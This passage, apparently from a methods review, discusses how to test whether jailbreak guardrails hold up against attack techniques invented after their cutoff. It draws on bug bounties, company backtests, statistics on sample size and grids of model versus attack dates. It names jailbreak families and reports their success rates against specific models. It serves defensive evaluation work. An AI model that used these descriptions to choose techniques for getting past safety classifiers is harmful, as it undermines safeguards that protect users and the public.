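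The scores before each update can't be used to estimate forward generalization. Ming and colleagues state that every round began in response to a threat that the version in service had let through. Suppose 40 new techniques reach a guardrail in three months. It misses 5% of the prompts that use 30 of them and 70% of the prompts that use the other ten. Its false negative rate averaged over the 40 techniques is about 21%, but if only the ten techniques it often misses start an update, the record will show 70%. The record can also understate the rate, because a jailbreak that the guardrail misses raises no alert and enters the record only if a customer complains or staff find it elsewhere.

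Some of the low scores also come from false alarms. On role-play, v0 caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts but blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones, so its main problem was false alarms on requests to play a character. On gambling, it caught only 42.6% of the harmful prompts.

The composition of the test sets is also unclear. Ming and colleagues describe them as harmful messages that the guardrail let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, with some harmless prompts written by staff. A guardrail tested only on its own errors would have an F1 of zero. The lowest score before an update was 24.62, so the sets must also contain cases the guardrail got right, but the paper doesn't give the proportion.

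None of the three techniques was clearly new, either, since public records of all three predate v0's release. Ming and colleagues call role-play one of the oldest techniques, the published attack that uses symbolic logic dates from 2025, and the one that uses classical Chinese dates from February 2026, a month before v0 went into service. Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 93.39 on the classical Chinese set, about 21 points more than v0, so v0's lower score reflects a gap in Sangfor's training data more than a technique that guard models in general could not handle. The three kinds of harm are not jailbreaks, because their wording is ordinary and only the subject was missing from training.

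One comparison in the table does bear on forward generalization. For each of the five threats after the first, we can compare v0 with the version just before the update for that threat, which had trained on the earlier threats but not on that one. Training on the earlier threats raised the score on the new one by about 7 points on average, and training on the new threat then added about 36. In this small sample, training on known threats helped only a little against the next one.

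Ming did this work as an intern at Sangfor, and two of the other researchers are on its staff, so they are reporting on their own company's product. The six threats they chose as representative of the fifteen do not include the one that the system failed to fix. They have published the test sets, so others can check how different guardrails perform on them.

### Admitting attacks that the guardrail already catches

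Sangfor's approach could become a prospective test if the company kept v0 running on a copy of the traffic, without acting on its decisions, and chose which techniques to include by a rule that ignored those decisions. Companies call this kind of run a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues used one for a month to measure how many messages Anthropic's newest classifiers would refuse. But attackers don't respond to a shadow copy, because they never see its decisions.

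Finding new attacks is harder. If one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a person who reads 10,000 random messages will find about ten, nearly all of them old. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to pick out candidates by testing whether any known source of attacks, meaning one attack method used on one model, can explain a recent run of attack prompts.

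For each known source, the method stores the model's internal representations of a set of prompts. It then counts how many of these prompts are at least as far from the source's centre as the new prompt. If there are 99 stored prompts and 49 are at least as far away, the p-value is (1 + 49)/(99 + 1) = 0.5. If none are, the p-value is 0.01. The method converts each p-value to $-\log p$, which gives 0.69 and 4.61, so a high number means the prompt fits the source poorly.

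The method averages these numbers over the last ten prompts, separately for each source, and takes the lowest average. If the averages for three known sources are 4.1, 0.9 and 3.8, the second source fits the prompts well, but if they are 4.1, 3.2 and 3.8, none of them does. The alarm goes off when the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Qian and colleagues set this threshold using only known sources. The alarm doesn't depend on whether a guardrail caught the prompts.

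In tests, the method detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and an alternative that uses the whole history of the stream detected 64.8%. An operator who relied on either would miss many new techniques, probably those that most resemble old ones, so the test set would over-represent unusual attacks. The method also assumes that someone has already separated the attacks from ordinary messages and that the attacker uses one source for a while. Real traffic mixes many users, so an operator would at least have to follow each account separately. It is best to have a person check each alarm.

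### Open challenges against a fixed defence

An open challenge invites people to break a defence within a set period, usually for money. Participants target that particular defence, so a challenge shows how attackers adapt to it, which a backtest does not. Anthropic has run several challenges on its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

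*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype. The team invited 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all requests in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and the top reward was $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

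The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable in a real product. The result doesn't carry over to the later versions because they refuse far less.

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the public demonstration that followed. The demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons, and the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

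Those five days don't reliably show how long the classifiers would have lasted in real use. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, which probably made participants try harder. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. In real use, Anthropic could also have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. The count of 339 participants is uncertain, because the same number of people passed the first question. It may leave out everyone who tried that question and failed.

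Later rounds were by invitation. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), one that ended on 18 May 2025 offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers that the company had not yet released. Participants then moved to a new round on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues give results for four successive systems, again with eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

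| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production round took an estimated 1,736 hours and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt. However, its 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two vulnerabilities on average at the two-stage system's rate, so finding one is not evidence of an improvement. The rounds also tested defences on different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards for the two-stage system.

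The count of zero for the two-stage system covers only people in the bounty. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A challenge tests a defence only against the people who take part, with the tools and rewards they have. The bounty is now a standing programme on deployed systems, with occasional rounds on unreleased classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The defence may change between reports in a standing programme, so each report needs to state which version it was made against.

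Most attempts in a challenge do not use new techniques. Anthropic lists encoding and role-play among the most successful strategies in the 2025 demonstration, and both are old families. The dates show only that people wrote the prompts after the freeze. A sponsor who wants a temporal holdout has to sort the attempts by technique, date each technique and keep the failed attempts. Otherwise, the challenge estimates the effort needed to find one successful attack, which is useful to an operator worried about determined attackers but is not the average success rate of new techniques.

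### Private sets held by third parties

Live traffic and challenges produce attacks aimed at one defence, so they are a poor way to compare products. If a weak guardrail attracts casual attackers and a strong one attracts experts, the strong one may have the worse record. A third party can avoid this problem by collecting attacks and running the same set on every product, but this leaves out how attackers would respond to each one.

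*BELLS*, by Dorn and colleagues, proposes "emerging failure tests" that would work this way. The tests would be small and cover many kinds of recent failure. Their builders would take examples from research papers, online forums and reports of new vulnerabilities, then generate variations. Dorn and colleagues want third parties involved because they don't consider a company's own measurements a solid basis for comparison. As the failures became familiar, some of the tests would join the benchmark's set for established failures.

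Dorn and colleagues completed only one test in 2024. It was for AI agents, systems that take a series of actions, and it contains no jailbreaks. It consists of 200 records of agents playing text adventure games, half with instructions to act ethically and half with instructions to act unethically. The safeguard has to classify each record by the type of instruction the agent was given.

Keeping the emerging failure tests private would not be enough to make them prospective, because a developer who can't see the prompts can still train on the forum post or paper they came from. MLCommons also withholds an attack set, and the same limit applies to secret versions of public techniques. The third party would need to record when each technique became public, require every developer to submit a frozen version with its dividing date, and test that version only on techniques that appeared later.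 Guardrails frozen in January and June would face different sets of techniques, so a fair ranking would use only those that appeared after both dates.

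## Working out how many new attacks are needed

A tester can write a thousand prompts with a new jailbreak technique in an afternoon, but those prompts will mostly succeed or fail together. A guardrail will probably miss most of them if its training included nothing similar, and will probably catch most of them if it can detect the technique. A temporal holdout estimates how often new techniques succeed, so its precision depends mainly on the number of techniques, and the tester has to wait for attackers to invent them.

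A large number of prompts can hide how few attacks a study covers. Maple and colleagues use 264 harmful requests and report results for eleven attacks. Combining every request with every attack gives 2,904 prompts per model, but the sample still contains only eleven attacks.

### What extra prompts add

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the prompts within a technique are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups (here, techniques). It is 1 if each technique always works or never works, and 0 if every technique has the same success rate. In the example from the opening section, four techniques succeed in 5%, 10%, 60% and 45% of attempts, an average of 30%. The variance of those rates is 0.054 and the variance of a single yes-or-no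 outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so $\rho$ is about 0.26.

If a tester writes $m$ prompts for each technique, the design effect is

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It is how many prompts, each from a different technique, would give an equally precise average. For 1,000 prompts from ten techniques and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20. The margin of error is about seven times as wide as for 1,000 independent prompts, because it grows with the square root of the design effect.

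Writing more prompts for the same ten techniques soon stops helping:

| Prompts per technique | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 500.5 | 20.0 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of techniques divided by $\rho$, so the limit here is 20. An eleventh technique would raise that limit by two, while the last 9,900 prompts in the table raised the effective sample size by less than two.

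The $\rho$ of 0.5 is an assumption. With a $\rho$ of 0.1, the 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones, and with 0.9, about 11. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect on ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for questions sharing a passage. That corresponds to a design effect of 9.3 and a $\rho$ of about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for a test that asks each maths question in ten languages, and only about 0.1 for another reading test. Rewordings of one jailbreak are probably more similar to each other than questions about one passage are, so 0.5 seems reasonable.

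Repeated attempts with the same prompt cause the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give how many of them were harmful. Readers can work out a rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

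### What a handful of techniques can show

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size, such as the 20 here, into a standard formula for a confidence interval, because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance. Miller's correction for grouped questions doesn't suit ten techniques either. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites statistical work showing that such corrections understate the error when there are few groups, and that the usual minimum is about 50.

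The simplest solution is to give each technique one verdict, success or failure, so that ten techniques count as ten trials however many prompts the tester runs. The tester can use the threshold from the opening section, where a technique succeeds if it works in at least 20% of attempts. Each verdict needs a fair number of attempts, because a technique with a true success rate of 10% will reach the threshold by luck in 26% of tests with ten attempts, but in only 0.2% of tests with 100.

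Let $p$ be the chance that the next new technique succeeds. If none of $n$ techniques has succeeded, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten techniques the bound is 26%. A tester who treated 1,000 prompts as independent would report 0.3% for the same result.

If three of the ten new techniques succeed, the estimated success rate is 30%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more would succeed only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and three or fewer would succeed equally rarely if it were at the upper end. The defence might therefore stop anywhere from about 35% to 93% of new techniques.

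To get a bound below 5%, a tester needs 59 techniques with no successes. Even a good defence may let one through. If 2% of new techniques get past it, the chance that all 59 fail is 0.98^59, or 30%. For the same bound, the tester needs 93 techniques to allow for one success and 124 to allow for two.

Testing ten new techniques is enough to expose a very weak defence. If half of all new techniques succeeded, all ten would fail in about one test in a thousand.

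Comparing two guardrails usually takes more techniques than bounding one. Suppose that 30% of new techniques get past one and 15% get past the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester needs about 95 techniques for each guardrail if the sets are different. Running both guardrails on the same techniques needs fewer, because a technique that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller recommends this for models. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the numbers in it give one half.)

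### How long the techniques take to arrive

Two dated records give a rough idea of the wait. JailbreaksOverTime contains 76 templates from ten months of 2023, or 7.6 a month. Sangfor's guardrail needed updates for 15 threat scenarios in two months of 2026, or 7.5 a month. At the second rate, the waits are:

| Aim | New techniques needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 26%, no successes | 10 | 1.3 |
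| Upper bound below 10%, no successes | 29 | 3.9 |
| Upper bound below 5%, no successes | 59 | 7.9 |
| Upper bound below 5%, one success | 93 | 12.4 |
| Upper bound below 1%, no successes | 299 | 39.9 |

The close match between the two rates is a coincidence, since they count different things. The 76 templates leave out many techniques from 2023, because Piet and colleagues took only general-purpose, single-message templates from one website. On the other hand, several templates may use the same technique, and the site may have listed some of the templates before the ten months began.

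Sangfor's 15 scenarios mix techniques with kinds of harm. Ming and colleagues identify seven of them. Four are techniques, if we count the attack in poorly covered languages that the system failed to fix, and three are kinds of harm. The full 15 must therefore include between four and twelve techniques, so collecting 59 would take between 10 and 30 months. The count leaves out every technique that the guardrail already stopped. It also partly reflects how fast the company could work. Its staff handled at most three or four scenarios a month before the company automated the process, and attackers probably didn't double their output when it did.

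Literature surveys give a wider range. Xu and colleagues kept 116 distinct jailbreak attacks from work published between 2022 and August 2026, or about two a month. At that rate, 59 new attacks would take more than two years. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They found 1,350 differently described jailbreak attacks and classed 628 as new when reported. That is about 15 a month, so 59 would take about four months.

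Most of this gap comes from deciding what counts as one attack. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known automated search under 29 names, and they treat their totals of new attacks as upper limits. Their categories can also be too coarse, since one holds 126 separate attacks that alter images. *Guarding the Guardrails* labelled most of its recorded attack conversations with more than one technique, so two "new" techniques may share a component and fail together. If 59 techniques fall into groups of about six, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect is 2 and they give about as much information as 30 independent techniques.

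A tester can get a better estimate than any of these by applying the planned admission rule to the past six months of public attacks and counting how many qualify. This takes a few days and doesn't require testing any attacks against the defence. The tester should then use the count to set the length of the test before collection begins.

### A longer window or a current defence

A longer window yields more techniques, but the defence may be replaced before the window closes. Sangfor's system completed fourteen updates in two months, about one every four days. At 7.5 threats a month, roughly one new threat arrives between updates. If a team froze one version and waited eight months to collect 59 techniques, it would get a precise result for a version that had since been replaced more than fifty times.

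The average also becomes harder to interpret. Attackers learn more about the defence over time, so a single rate for the whole window may be too high for the early months and too low for the later ones. Splitting the window would show the change, but with seven or eight techniques a month, each part would have a very wide interval.

If a company rarely updates its defence, it is worth collecting new techniques for six months or more. If it has to decide within three months, it can expect about 22 techniques, and a clean result on those gives an upper bound of 13%. The company can report that bound and keep collecting for the next decision.

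A company that updates every few days can pool its versions. It saves each one, then tests every new technique on the version that was in service just before the technique appeared. If technique $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of succeeding against its version, and the results are independent, the chance of a clean result is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar p)^n,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. A clean run of 59 therefore still gives an upper bound of 5% on the average, even though the versions differ. The result applies to the company's whole process of updating, which is what customers depend on, but it doesn't show whether today's version is better than last month's.

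### Attackers outside the sample

All of these bounds treat the techniques as random draws from a stable supply, and assume that the next technique will come from the same supply. Kaur shows why this assumption matters with a hypothetical defence that stops everything in the tested population but fails on one kind of attack that the test almost never includes. The result will be clean however many attacks the tester runs, but if real attackers mostly use that kind, nearly all of their attempts will succeed. A bound on the success rate in the tested population doesn't limit the rate in another population unless the tester has a reason to think that the two are alike. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would let a tester check this.

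The assumption is fairly safe for casual misuse. People who copy jailbreaks from forums this month will probably copy similar ones next month, so a sample from those forums represents them well. An inventive attacker has no reason to use methods like those in the sample, and one who knows that a guardrail has stopped 59 public techniques can rule them all out and look for something else. For example, nobody in the bounty programme for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers found a universal jailbreak for them, but expert attackers outside it did.

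Persistence matters even if the assumption holds. If each new technique has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who invents 20 independent ones has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and can then reuse it until somebody notices.

For this kind of attacker, a tester can learn more from hiring experts than from waiting longer for new attacks. Kaur compares test procedures by how much their results differ between weak and strong defences. Suppose an expert team breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones, while 20% of new techniques get past a weak defence and 10% get past a strong one. If the expert team fails, the odds that the defence is weak fall by a factor of nine. Each new technique that fails multiplies those odds by only 0.8/0.9, so it takes 19 failures in a row, or about two and a half months of collecting, to match the evidence from the expert team's failure.

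The 90% and 10% are Kaur's illustrations, so a real team would have to measure its own rates on defences known to be weak or strong. If it broke 90% of the weak ones and 85% of the strong ones, its failure to break a new defence would reduce the odds that the defence is weak by only a third. Each campaign counts as a single trial, because experts choose each prompt in light of the last answer. A team that sends a hundred prompts and fails has produced one result, and a second independent result requires a different team starting from scratch.

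## Separating weak generalization from other causes of failure

Suppose new techniques succeed against a model 40% of the time, while techniques from before its dividing date succeed 10% of the time. Poor forward generalization could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the old and new attacks. The two groups usually differ in more than their dates, and some of those differences would produce a gap even if the model had trained on both.

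### Other reasons why later attacks succeed more often

Attackers may have developed the late attacks on the model under test, which could make them more successful against it. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to build jailbreak prompts against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and then replayed each generation's prompts on the other three. The prompts obtained harmful answers in 12.3% to 33.7% of attempts on the generation they were built for, and in 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. If attackers developed the late attacks on the model under test and the early ones on something else, a gap of 20 points could appear even if the model were equally familiar with both.

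Xu and colleagues define two measures that help detect attacks tuned to a particular model. The transfer ratio divides an attack's success rate on a target by its rate on the model the attacker developed it on. The concentration index converts an attack's success rates on several models into shares of their total, then adds up the squares of the shares. An attack that succeeds equally often on three models has an index of 0.33, the lowest possible for three. One that succeeds 50% of the time on the first model and 5% on each of the other two has an index of 0.71. If a late attack has a high index and succeeds mainly on the model under test, its inventor probably tuned it to that model.

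Publication also favors attacks that succeed. Suppose attackers try 50 ideas on a model and publish only the ten that work. Nearly all of the published attacks will succeed when retested on that model, although it stopped four out of five ideas. A second model that also fails on a fifth of all ideas, but whose failures are unrelated to the first model's, would fail on about two of the ten. Old attacks went through the same selection, but on older models, so selection raises a recent model's measured failure rate more on late attacks than on old ones. This makes the model's forward generalization look worse than it is.

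Late attacks may simply be stronger against every model, for example because they use more attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. They also compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One keeps rewriting the request, and the other puts it inside a nested fictional story. When rewriting had up to 25 attempts per request and the story had one, rewriting led by 32 points. With at most five attempts each, it trailed by 50. (The second setup also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.)

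Extra attempts can produce harmful answers even without a jailbreak. In the same study, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to 50 plain requests in the main test. With 100 answers sampled per request, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Attacks that adapt to a defence also succeed more often than fixed ones, so a later test set with more adaptive attacks will look stronger regardless of when its attacks were invented.

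Old and new attacks may carry different harmful requests. When Maple and colleagues sent requests without a jailbreak, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. If the old attacks asked about violent crime and the new ones asked for sexual content, the unsafe rates would differ by almost 19 points even without jailbreaks. Subtracting the plain-request rate doesn't fix the comparison, because the effect of jailbreaks varies by subject. In this benchmark, jailbreaks lowered the rate for sexual content to 17.67%. The tester should give every attack the same requests.

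Finally, the judge may have changed. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models on requests translated into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model with detailed scoring instructions found four (2.7%). The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The language model is not always the strictest judge, though. For the nested-story attack, it found a 37.3% success rate, while a trained classifier found no successes.

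*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested published judges on 330 answers that contained no explicit refusal. People had labelled 73 of these (22%) as successful jailbreaks. By its published precision and recall, one benchmark's judge would have counted 305 (92%), and a judge based on the guardrail Llama Guard would have counted none. Upgrading the language model behind a judge can change the results as much as replacing the judge. When Huang and colleagues ran the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark, on GPT-5.1, the judge missed every successful jailbreak.

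To keep a change of judge from affecting the comparison, the tester can save every answer and have one judge score all of them again. People should also label a sample from the old attacks and a sample from the new ones, since a judge that reads role-play correctly may misread translations. If the judge's errors differ between the two groups, the rates won't be comparable even though the same judge scored both.

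### Arranging models and attacks by date

Even with the same requests, number of attempts and judge, the new attacks may be harder for every model. The main way to check this is to test several models of different ages against attacks of different ages and arrange the results in a grid. In this hypothetical grid, a holdout cell is one where the attack appeared after the model's dividing date.

| Model's dividing date | Attacks from 2023 | Attacks from 2024 | Attacks from 2025 |
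|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | known | **holdout** | **holdout** |
| December 2024 | known | known | **holdout** |
| December 2025 | known | known | known |

"Known" attacks are ones the developers could have trained on, whether or not they did. A row compares one model's results on old and new attacks, but the new attacks may be harder. A column compares models that could have trained on the same attacks with models that couldn't, but the later models may be better at refusing in general. The tester needs both comparisons to separate weak generalization from these other explanations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison of searched strings and past-tense questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o was a small grid of this kind.

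The tester has to run every cell rather than copy rates from the literature because, as *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) notes, the meaning of a reported success rate depends on the dataset, model, judge and protocol. For attacks that adapt to the target, the tester must choose between replaying saved prompts and rerunning the whole method on each model. Replaying favours the attack on the model used to develop the prompts. Rerunning treats the models equally, but it takes more work and tests the method rather than any particular prompt.

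### JailMeter's grid

Huang and colleagues tested eleven jailbreak methods on each of twelve models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. They ordered the models by release date and the methods by publication date. They used the same 60 harmful questions with every method, ten from each of six categories, and the same judge scored all the answers. The judge is a small model that the researchers trained to imitate a slower system of several cooperating language-model agents. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response completely answers the original question, and it agreed with human labels on 95.15% of the 330 test answers.

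The grid therefore holds the requests and the judge fixed. Which cells are holdouts depends on the methods' dates. One of the eleven methods is a collection of hand-written prompts from online platforms, some of which circulated before the other methods existed. The other ten became public between October 2023 and October 2024. All ten are new to a model finished before October 2023. Only two are new to a model finished at the end of June 2024: the past-tense attack and a method that splits a question over several messages. A model finished after October 2024 has no holdout cells.

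Ordering the models by release date is also a weak basis for this distinction, because eight of the twelve models are OpenAI's, and a company can change a model on its own servers after release.

They report that success rates fall for newer models, most clearly within a family, and take this as a sign of better safety training. But many of the methods were new to the older models, while few or none were new to the newest ones, so the drop could reflect general improvement, training on these particular methods, or both. The grid is good evidence that newer models better resist attacks from 2023 and 2024, but it has no results for the newest models on techniques invented after they were finished.

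The older models' higher rates are what we would expect if models generalize badly to later attacks, but the older models may also have been worse at refusing in general. Huang and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini whenever a method needed a model to work on, so the search may have fitted some of the prompts to those models.

A low attack success rate can also have a cause unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated, multi-step jailbreak and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. A small old model might therefore do well in a holdout cell without having generalized.

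Several methods also scored far below their originally reported results. Huang and colleagues explain that methods that reword or split a request can change what it asks for, so the model cooperates but answers a different question. Publishing only successful attacks would also cause scores to drop on retesting, and the grid can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Dividing the gap between harder attacks and unfamiliarity

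A grid makes it possible to estimate how much of a gap comes from unfamiliarity. The smallest useful one has two models and two groups of attacks, as in this invented example:

| | Old attacks | New attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Later model | 8% | 18% | 10 points |

The later model's developers finished it after the new attacks appeared, so they could train on both groups. Its 10-point gap is then an estimate of how much harder the new attacks are. The earlier model has the same disadvantage and is also unfamiliar with the new attacks. If $S_E$ and $S_L$ are the attack success rates for the earlier and later models, the part due to unfamiliarity is

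$$U = [S_E(\text{new}) - S_E(\text{old})] - [S_L(\text{new}) - S_L(\text{old})] = 30 - 10 = 20 \text{ points}.$$

This assumes that the gap between the two models would have been the same on the old and new attacks if both models could have trained on the new ones. The gap is 2 points on the old attacks, so the earlier model's rate on the new ones would have been 20%. The rise from 10% to 20% reflects harder attacks, and the rise from 20% to 40% reflects unfamiliarity.

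The assumption fails if the later model's developers did not train equally hard against the two groups of attacks. Suppose they had recently suffered from the new attacks and trained much harder against them than against the old ones, and that with equal effort the later model would have had a 28% rate on the new attacks instead of 18%. Its gap would then have been 20 points, leaving only 10 for unfamiliarity. If instead the developers never trained on some of the new attacks, unfamiliarity explains part of the later model's gap too, and the original estimate of 20 points is too low.

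The comparison also fails if attackers developed the new attacks on the earlier model, which is likely, since that model was the one available at the time. If their tuning added 12 points to the 40%, only 8 points can be attributed to unfamiliarity. The tester should drop attacks whose inventors used either model, or rerun each attack's full method on both.

The later model may also be more capable. If the new attacks use complicated disguises that only the later model can follow, its gap will be larger than the earlier model's would have been with the same training, and the calculation will understate the effect of unfamiliarity.

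"Differed equally" could mean by the same number of points or by the same ratio, and the choice can change the result. It matters little in the example, where the earlier model's rate on old attacks is 1.25 times the later model's. By ratio, we would expect the earlier model's rate on new attacks to be 1.25 × 18%, or 22.5%, so unfamiliarity accounts for 17.5 points instead of 20. But suppose the rates on old and new attacks were 20% and 40% for the earlier model and 5% and 15% for the later one. If we assume an equal difference in points, unfamiliarity accounts for 10 points of the earlier model's rate on new attacks. If we assume an equal ratio, that rate should have been 60%, so the actual 40% would mean that unfamiliarity lowered it by 20 points. The calculation is more trustworthy when the two models have similar rates on old attacks, and the tester should choose the scale before seeing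 the results.

The estimate is also imprecise, because it combines four averages. Suppose each group has ten techniques, the success rates vary between techniques with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the two models' rates on the same technique have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of $U$ is then about 13 points, so an estimate of 20 points has a 95% interval of about −6 to 46. With 40 techniques in each group, the interval would be about 7 to 33.

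### Old techniques against successive generations

The calculation uses the later model as a reference, which is easiest to defend if later models resist old attacks at least as well as earlier models do. JailMeter's results are consistent with this, but two studies from 2026 show that later models sometimes resist old attacks less well.

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) is the first version of the Gemma study. Its search starts from 400 HarmBench requests and combines six strategies, such as role-play and impersonating an authority, with one of five encodings or none. It keeps the most successful prompt for each combination of strategy, encoding and kind of harm. Mitra ran the search three times against each of the four Gemma generations.

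The overall success rate was 59.4% on Gemma 1, 45.5% on Gemma 2, 68.7% on Gemma 3 and 33.9% on Gemma 4. For misinformation requests, it rose from 29% on Gemma 2 to 99% on Gemma 3, then fell to 77% on Gemma 4. But for harassment requests, it fell from 28.7% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4, and for three categories it reached zero on Gemma 4.

The search produced new prompts for each generation, so these results don't come from replaying old ones. A test with plain requests found the same rise and fall between generations, and the search added only 7 to 14 points to the plain-request results. Most of the change therefore comes from how readily each generation answers harmful requests, disguised or not. Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 did worse because it was the first generation to accept images, but acknowledges that changes in training data or method could also explain it.

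The size of these percentages is doubtful. According to the revised version of the study, the first version's replay rates counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, and a judge found most of those answers harmless. For prompts replayed on Gemma 3, the rate dropped from 44–46% to 4.5–6.7%. The rates for prompts on their own generation are also much lower in the revision (at most 33.7%, down from 68.7%), so the misinformation figures probably count harmless answers too. The first version's judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, also agreed only weakly with a larger model about which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.15 on 52 answers). Gemma 3 is still the most vulnerable generation in the revision, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

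*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a similar reversal in Anthropic's models. The study ran two old methods, tree search and persuasion, against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests for each method. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and refines them using the target's answers. In the persuasion method, it rewrites the request once, without feedback, using a strategy such as an appeal to authority. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, called the answer harmful.

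| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and had the highest rate, though its rate on child-safety requests under tree search was about half of Fable 5's. Some of the difference under tree search is because Fable 5 returned more empty responses, which can't be harmful (43.9% of attempts, compared with 23.6% for Fable 5.1). Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 9.74% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1. The same adjustment barely changes the persuasion results (0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1).

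Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, and concludes that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. One argument for this is that a stronger attacker should do better with both methods, whereas the large increase is in persuasion. This isn't fully convincing, because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, so a stronger attacker might improve persuasion more than tree search. Franco could settle the question by running Fable 5 against the newer attacker, but hasn't done so. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also depends on the judging rule. If one or two votes out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the highest rate instead of Fable 5.1.

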